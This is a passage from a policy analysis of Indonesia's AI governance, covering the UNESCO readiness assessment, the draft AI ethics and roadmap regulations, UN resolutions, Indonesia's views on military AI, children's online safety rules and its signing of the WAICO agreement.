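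To help governments apply the Recommendation, UNESCO developed its Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), a set of quantitative and qualitative questions about a country. The questions cover five dimensions:

- laws and regulation
- society and culture
- the economy
- science and education
- technology and infrastructure

Rumah Pemilu's *UNESCO Launches Instrument for Assessment of a Country's AI Readiness* reports that UNESCO launched the exercise in Jakarta on 27 May 2024. Patria described it at the time as a way for countries to see how ready they were to adopt global ethical standards, according to VOI's *Accelerate AI Ethics Adoption, Kominfo And UNESCO Launch AI RAM In Indonesia*. A team of Indonesian experts then worked with UNESCO and Kominfo. They consulted more than 500 people in five regions, from Aceh to Bali, including officials, academics, company representatives and members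 of civil society.

Kominfo received the report at an event in South Jakarta on 4 October 2024, according to OpenGov Asia's *AI Readiness* (2024). The text was not yet final because UNESCO still wanted comments from invited groups. UNESCO published it in February 2025, in the same week as the Paris summit, according to The Jakarta Post's *Are we ready for AI research in Indonesia* (2025).

### What UNESCO found and recommended

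UNESCO (2024) reports three main findings in its October summary. People worried about losing their jobs to AI, especially in rural areas, while those in cities talked more about using it responsibly. Few were aware that AI can reinforce bias and discrimination, even though Indonesia has many ethnic groups. AI research received less funding in Indonesia than in neighbouring countries.

The first finding supports Patria's decision to raise jobs at Bletchley. It is weaker evidence about Indonesians in general, because people who attend policy workshops are unlikely to be typical of the population. The finding on bias also suggests that consultation has a limit, because people who do not know that an AI system can discriminate against them will not raise it as a problem, however many of them UNESCO asks.

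UNESCO made three groups of recommendations:

1. **Regulation:** build on Indonesia's existing circular on AI ethics, and keep the new rules comprehensive and in line with international standards.
2. **Institutions:** create a National Agency for Artificial Intelligence to coordinate policy across ministries, set standards and guide investment.
3. **Capacity:** give people fair access to AI education, resources and infrastructure, particularly researchers and start-ups outside the capital.

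The third recommendation points to a shortage of skills and an uneven spread of facilities, which UNESCO continued to raise. In June 2025 Irakli Khodeli, who heads its work on AI ethics, praised Indonesian officials as "very serious in their engagement" with the assessment but pointed to gaps in the country's capacity (The Jakarta Post, *RI on course for ethical AI despite capacity gaps, UNESCO says*, 2025).

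Connectivity looks better by comparison, if Indonesia's figure of more than 80 percent online is right. But while a cheap phone and an internet connection are enough to use a chatbot, AI research needs computing power, training and money, which are harder to find outside Jakarta.

Kominfo, the ministry in charge of AI, was UNESCO's partner in the assessment and also one of the bodies it assessed. This probably made officials more willing to provide information and accept the results, but it also made the exercise less independent than an outside audit. Kominfo's involvement makes the recommendation for a new national agency more credible, because such an agency could take over some of the ministry's role.

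A RAM assesses a country rather than individual AI systems. It can show that Indonesia lacks a law or enough trained researchers, but it can't show whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice, whether a bank's model discriminates against borrowers, or whether a frontier model could help someone attack a power grid. It also provides no evidence of whether companies obey existing rules. A country could do well in all five dimensions and still have no means of checking the risks it acknowledged at Bletchley.

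### First in Southeast Asia

Indonesia was the first country in Southeast Asia to complete the assessment, and its officials have often said so. Patria mentioned it after the Paris summit, and in June 2025 he presented the findings at UNESCO's global forum on AI ethics in Bangkok, according to Antara News' *Indonesia shares AI-RAM insights at UNESCO Global Forum* (2025). Indonesia's deputy delegate to UNESCO was still citing the assessment in May 2026, as RRI's *Indonesia Advances Ethical AI Readiness with UNESCO Framework* (2026) reports.

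The review has some value as a credential, because Indonesia can explain to other governments how to organise one across a large archipelago and share its findings. A neighbouring country starting its own assessment might find that more useful than a speech on ethics.

Being first, however, reflects only timing. About 60 countries were using the RAM by 2024, and completing it does not mean a country has passed. The claim that Indonesia won "remarkable appreciation" in Paris comes from Patria himself. The assessment would be a stronger credential if Indonesia could show that it had acted on the recommendations.

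### From the ethics circular to the presidential regulations

Indonesia already had one national text on AI ethics when UNESCO arrived. In December 2023, seven weeks after Bletchley, Kominfo issued a circular asking companies that develop AI and public and private operators of electronic systems to respect values such as inclusivity, security, transparency, accountability and the protection of personal data. As a ministerial circular, it is guidance and carries no penalties, but a company that disregards it may still break a law such as the 2022 data protection act.

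The ministry, now called Komdigi, has since drafted two presidential regulations, one on AI ethics and one on a national roadmap for 2026 to 2029. The president can issue such regulations without a vote in parliament. They rank above a circular and can bind ministries, but they cannot create criminal offences.

In June 2026 Hafid said specific AI rules were urgently needed, according to Antara News' *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia* (2026). By the end of that month her ministry had sent both drafts to the State Secretariat, which prepares texts for the president. Juwita (2026), in *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch*, describes the drafts as combining broad principles with an effort to attract investment in talent and infrastructure. According to her headline, American technology companies were putting pressure on the government at the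 time.

The roadmap is mostly about using more AI. *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programs* (Widianto, 2026) reports that the roadmap would guide ministries and regional governments in adopting the technology, particularly in the president's priority programmes, which include a $15 billion free meals scheme. The ministry presented its rules as a way to encourage productive use, according to *AI regulation aims to boost productive use of technology* (Antara News, 2026). Limiting harm is therefore mainly the job of the ethics regulation.

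Neither draft moved quickly after June. In September, Patria defended the roadmap's five-year period, saying a ten-year policy would be too slow to change, and said the government was still preparing the ethics rules, according to Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026). A few days later, The Jakarta Post's editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) called executive orders and decrees "fundamentally insufficient" for such a consequential technology. The newspaper has a point about penalties, since serious ones would require an act of parliament. But a presidential regulation on AI could come into force sooner, and Indonesia did not yet have one.

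On 20 October the government was still preparing the AI roadmap and the ethics regulation, and Hafid insisted that AI development must remain under Indonesian control (Wicaksono, *Indonesia Siapkan Aturan Etika AI dan Peta Jalan Nasional*, 2026). In late November the Russian technology press article *В Индонезии формируют национальную модель управления ИИ* (Открытые системы, 2026) described the roadmap as prepared and the accompanying regulation as a draft. The ethics regulation was apparently still unsigned going into December 2026, and the 2023 circular remained Indonesia's general text on AI ethics.

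UNESCO's proposal for a national agency had not fared better: Indonesia still had no single authority for AI, as Fitriani and Pandie noted.

The draft that Открытые системы describes would sort AI systems by risk and set special requirements for the most sensitive uses. Finance and healthcare are likely candidates, since Patria called for strict risk mitigation in both in October, according to Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026). Setting requirements by use suits the harms he listed at Bletchley better than those in the Declaration. A regulator can set conditions for a model that approves loans because its use is known, but the same frontier model might help a student with homework and a criminal with a cyberattack. Rules that depend only on where a company deploys AI could miss the cyberattack.

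Komdigi has begun to address part of that gap by planning rules on attacks by AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps with little supervision. CNN Indonesia reported in November that the planned rules involve cooperation with BSSN, the national cybersecurity agency. They could help Indonesian institutions prepare for and respond to attacks, but they would not give Indonesia a way to examine a foreign model before its release.

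## Resolutions, the UN dialogue and the China-initiated AI organisation

At the Bletchley summit, Nezar Patria asked for statements on AI that all countries could help to write. The UN General Assembly already worked that way, since any of its 193 member states can propose a resolution and each has one vote. But its resolutions on AI are non-binding recommendations. Indonesia went further in July 2026, when it signed the treaty founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), though the treaty appears to require little of its members.

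### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

In 2024 the United States and China each led an AI resolution that the General Assembly adopted. The American one, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), passed without a vote on 21 March as resolution 78/265. It promotes safe AI that benefits sustainable development, and it stresses human rights in the design and use of the technology.

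The Chinese resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly resolution 78/311), passed by consensus on 1 July 2024. It encourages richer countries to help poorer ones with training, joint laboratories and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms". It also asks for more financing, and for developers of language models to take multilingualism into account in their training data. Its neutrally worded call for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI suits China, because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to it.

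Indonesia sponsored the Chinese text, in keeping with Patria's request for technology transfer at Bletchley eight months earlier. It is one of 28 countries named on the draft of 25 June, along with fellow ASEAN members Cambodia and Laos. The Assembly adopted that draft unchanged.

Indonesia's position on the American text is less clear. It is not among the 55 countries in the United Nations record of the draft, where Singapore is the only ASEAN member. Nor is it among the governments that publicly backed the text a week before its adoption, which are listed in the EEAS's *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). Governments could still add their names afterwards, and UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* puts the final number of backers at more than 120, besides the United States. Indonesia was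 not an early supporter, but it may have added its name later.

Sponsorship matters a little more when a resolution passes by consensus, because there is no vote to show who supported it. Consensus means only that no state disliked the text enough to demand a vote, while a sponsor has chosen to put its name on it. Still, sponsoring a resolution takes little effort, and a list of sponsors does not show who wrote the text or who fought for which paragraph.

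It also does not show that a sponsor of one text opposed the other. Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia are on both printed lists, and the Chinese resolution reaffirms the American one by name. Indonesia's early choice suggests at most that the country cared more about capacity-building, or that it worked more closely with China than with the United States that spring.

### What Indonesia wants on military AI

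Both countries' diplomats kept military uses out of the capacity-building resolution. The General Assembly addressed those uses in resolution 79/239 of December 2024, which invited governments to submit views on military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. Indonesia replied on 11 April with its fullest statement on any AI risk (Indonesia, 2025).

Indonesia wants the UN to discuss military uses of AI well beyond autonomous weapons, including autonomous cyberwarfare, radar jamming, logistics, medical evacuation and war planning. It also wants to discuss better sensors for finding submarines, because these could upset the balance between nuclear powers that rely on submarines to survive a first strike. Indonesia accepts that AI may make armies more precise and help them spare civilians, but weighs this against the risks of arms races, misidentified targets, accidental escalation and armed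 groups acquiring the technology.

Indonesia's gravest concern is that states will build AI into the systems that command and control nuclear weapons. It warns that this would pose "existential risks", since a fault or a false alarm could then contribute to a launch. It wants nuclear-armed states to keep meaningful human control over these weapons until they have eliminated them. Antara did not report Patria mentioning catastrophic risk at Bletchley, but Indonesia's diplomats in New York raised it. The danger they described comes from nuclear weapons, however, and AI gave them a new argument for disarmament, the remedy Indonesia has sought for decades.

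Indonesia argues that the UN Charter and humanitarian law already apply to military AI, and that states should check a system's legality at every stage from procurement to evaluation. Where no specific rule exists, Indonesia appeals to "the laws of humanity and the dictates of public conscience". These words come from the Martens clause, which dates from the 1899 Hague Peace Conference. The clause prevents a state from claiming that anything not forbidden by treaty is legal, but it gives a commander little guidance about a particular system.

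In the submission, Indonesia concedes with unusual candour that the concept of meaningful human control does not yet answer the legal, moral and technical questions, and that states still have to agree on what "meaningful" requires. Four days earlier, in a statement to the UN Disarmament Commission, Indonesia (2025) had called such control a "core principle". In practice, an officer who has ten seconds to approve each target that a system proposes is formally in control but may have no time to find a mistake. A rule could require a minimum time for review, access to the underlying evidence, or the power to stop an attack already under way, but Indonesia does not choose among such options.

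It also calls on states to make sure that technology firms comply with international law, and on the firms to monitor and report the risks of their products. It asks governments to share their national policies on military AI and, "where appropriate", their capabilities. That qualification would let a military withhold whatever it considers sensitive.

Indonesia adds that all states should have an equal voice in writing the rules, however little AI they have. It calls for "legal and regulatory governance frameworks" but does not say whether it wants a treaty.

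Indonesia says that governance must not limit developing countries' access to AI or attach conditions to it. This demand is the hardest to reconcile with the rest, because Indonesia also wants to stop the technology from spreading to armed groups, and the usual way to do this is to restrict exports. The same image-recognition software can find people stranded by a flood or targets to attack. Indonesia asks for a "balanced approach", but an exporting government would still have to decide which buyers to refuse, and those would probably be developing countries.

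Autonomous weapons have a separate process. Resolution 79/62 led to informal consultations in 2025, and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), resolution 80/57, followed that December. It calls on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms, to finish the elements of a possible instrument "with a view to future negotiations". A government that supports this wording favours moving towards talks but does not commit to any limit on its own weapons. A vote records only yes, no or abstain, so the submission is a better guide to Indonesia's views.

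### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments discuss AI rules without negotiating a treaty. Senior officials from 108 member states came to Geneva. Meutya Hafid, the digital minister, attended on behalf of President Prabowo Subianto.

Hafid called for interoperability between countries' AI rules, within a framework that each country could adapt to its needs and readiness, according to Antara's *Indonesia urges people-centered AI governance at first UN AI forum* (2026). She opposed forcing countries to regulate AI in the same way. Three weeks earlier, she had called for a common ASEAN framework. The two positions are compatible if the ASEAN framework would let members recognise one another's rules, but not if it would replace those rules.

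She also asked for practical help:

- training and other capacity-building
- technology partnerships
- greater access to cloud computing
- AI models based on local languages
- financing open to all countries

Most of this was already in resolution 78/311, which was two years old by then. Cloud computing was the most concrete addition. A researcher in Makassar who cannot afford the chips to train a model could rent them by the hour, provided that someone subsidises the price or the research budget. But renting from a foreign provider deepens the dependence Hafid had complained about in June. Local-language models raise a similar problem, since a foreign company could build a good Bahasa Indonesia model and keep control of it. Antara's report mentions no government or company that offered to pay for any of this.

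### Children, the subject on which Indonesia has a rule to show

Hafid did bring one completed regulation to Geneva, Government Regulation No. 17 of 2025 (PP TUNAS), which Indonesia had enacted in March 2025. It restricts under-16s' access to digital platforms that the government classifies as high-risk. As a government regulation, it is binding and ranks above the presidential regulations on AI that the ministry was still drafting.

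Hafid told the Dialogue that the government had dealt with about five million children's accounts in the first five months of implementation. The figure shows that platforms responded to the rule, but it is much weaker evidence that children are safer, because a child can open a new account with a false age, and some already have several accounts.

PP TUNAS is also an imperfect model for AI governance. It controls who may use a platform, but many AI harms depend on how a developer built the system. Keeping a 14-year-old off a social network does not stop a classmate from using an image generator to make a sexual deepfake of her. The regulation matters abroad mainly because a large developing country has written a rule for foreign technology companies and begun to apply it.

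Hafid went beyond interoperability when she asked countries to harmonise their regulations and develop international standards to protect children from exploitation by algorithms. This is an exception to her objection to uniform rules. It may be easy to defend, since governments agree about child abuse far more than about data or competition, but other countries could ask for exceptions of their own.

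By September Indonesia belonged to the Global Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of AI. The leaders of France, Spain, Kenya and Australia chaired a session on the coalition's work during the General Assembly in New York on 22 September, where the coalition launched a roadmap for 2026–2027. The roadmap covers safety and privacy by design, accountability, safety-testing standards, AI literacy, deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. Antara's *At UN forum, Indonesia advocates for child rights in the AI era* (2026) reports Hafid as saying that some 70 million Indonesian children were growing up with AI and that their safety could not be left "to algorithms".

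The roadmap comes closer than PP TUNAS to regulating AI itself, especially on safety testing. One test might measure how a chatbot replies when a user who appears to be 12 asks about self-harm. Such tests would be a modest way for Indonesia to begin evaluating models. They require Indonesian-speaking testers and child psychologists more than a large computing centre, and foreign developers are unlikely to do them well without local help.

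### What Indonesia signed in Shanghai

China proposed WAICO in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, nine days after Hafid spoke in Geneva, Airlangga Hartarto signed the founding agreement for Indonesia in Shanghai. Antara reports that he was following a directive Prabowo gave at a cabinet meeting on 13 July. Airlangga said Indonesia needed to be directly involved in global AI governance, and that membership would help close the AI gap between rich and poor countries.

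Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed that day. Twelve were Asian and ten African, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and the others included Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Serbia and Belarus. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, but WAICO is not a UN body.

The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation with legal personality, so it can sign contracts, own property and employ staff in its own name. None of the safety summits produced anything similar. The organisation's members commit to respecting the UN Charter, consulting widely and putting people at the centre of AI development. The agreement also covers the organisation's functions, structure, decision-making and membership.

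The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV (2026) described three lines of work for WAICO. First, it will train people and organise joint research, with developing countries in mind. Second, it will match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encourage open-source projects. Third, it will support the UN while promoting a "fair and reasonable" system of global governance. CCTV added that membership does not affect cooperation with third parties or place unnecessary limits on a member's AI development.

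This is China's account of its own project, but Antara's summary of the agreement also mentions no duty to change domestic law, test models or buy Chinese technology. The likely drawback for Indonesia is that an organisation that matches buyers with suppliers from a headquarters in Shanghai will probably introduce its members to a good deal of Chinese technology.

Signatories still had to ratify the agreement. China's legislature did so on 6 November, and three days later the foreign ministry said China had been the first, as Yicai (2026) reported. On 18 November the Russian government decided to accept the agreement, according to Sputnik (2026). Since China was first, Indonesia had not ratified by early November, although its government was already calling the country a founding member. Under Indonesia's treaty law of 2000, parliament must approve agreements on matters such as defence and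 sovereignty, while the president can ratify many others by regulation.

By then China counted 38 founding members. Brunei and Vietnam had signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Their signatures brought the number of ASEAN signatories to at least seven of eleven.

| ASEAN members | Early sponsor of the 2024 resolutions | WAICO |
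|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Cambodia, Laos | Chinese text | Signed 16 July 2026 |
| Malaysia, Myanmar | Neither | Signed 16 July 2026 |
| Brunei, Vietnam | Neither | Signed 31 July 2026 |
| Singapore | American text | Not among the named signatories |
| Philippines, Thailand, Timor-Leste | Neither | Not among the named signatories |

Singapore's apparent absence matters most for Indonesia's regional plans, because Singapore led work on the ASEAN Guide and would be hard to leave out of any common framework.

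### Free and active, or useful to China?

Indonesia's government can present joining WAICO as an example of its free and active foreign policy, because it joined this China-initiated organisation while applying to join the OECD and trading with the United States. Critics can answer that Indonesia has given legitimacy to a Chinese attempt to shape the rules for AI. Both descriptions can be correct, because Indonesia's motives for joining are separate from what China gains.

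China benefits from Indonesia's signature. Indonesia is a large democracy and a G20 member, so its membership makes it harder to dismiss WAICO as a group of countries friendly to Beijing. At the launch, Xi Jinping urged countries to oppose "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI, apparently a reference to American export controls. Indonesia did not have to endorse the speech, but by signing the day before, it helped Xi speak as the founder of a broad organisation. Airlangga went further than diplomacy required when he called AI the next chapter in cooperation between Indonesia and China (Xinhua, *AI becomes next chapter for Indonesia-China cooperation*, 2026).

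The members nevertheless do not look like a bloc. Brazil, Serbia, South Africa and Georgia all signed the WAICO agreement after being early sponsors of the American resolution in 2024. Joining does not require Indonesia's doctrine either, since Malaysia, Vietnam and Brunei also joined. The prospect of cheap training and technology is enough to explain most of these decisions. Both its doctrine and its long-standing demand for help with AI made it easy for Indonesia to join.

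Washington's reaction is a harder test of whether Indonesia can keep both relationships. Yuniar (2026), in *Indonesia’s AI ambitions test US-China balancing act*, reports analysts' warnings that membership could reduce Indonesia's access to American AI models and proprietary technology. Indonesia's trade agreement with the United States also obliges it to consult Washington before entering digital trade pacts that could jeopardise American interests. WAICO does not look like a trade pact, because its reported functions include no rules on tariffs or data flows, but the United States could argue that an organisation for matching buyers with suppliers comes close to one. Even then, the agreement would require only consultation and would not give Washington a veto.

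In September 2026, two months after the signing, Antara carried the headline "Indonesia, US expand AI, child online protection cooperation". This suggests that joining WAICO had not shut Indonesia out of American partnerships. It is weak evidence for anything more, because cooperation on child safety requires little of the United States and is uncontroversial in Washington. Decisions about advanced chips for Indonesian data centres, or about access to the most capable American models, would be much better evidence.

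Indonesia can also still partly control how useful it is to China. It could delay ratification until it knows what training and computing power WAICO will provide. After joining, it could oppose Chinese proposals that would harm its OECD bid or its dealings with the United States. It has had little occasion to do either so far, because China was still setting up the organisation in November.
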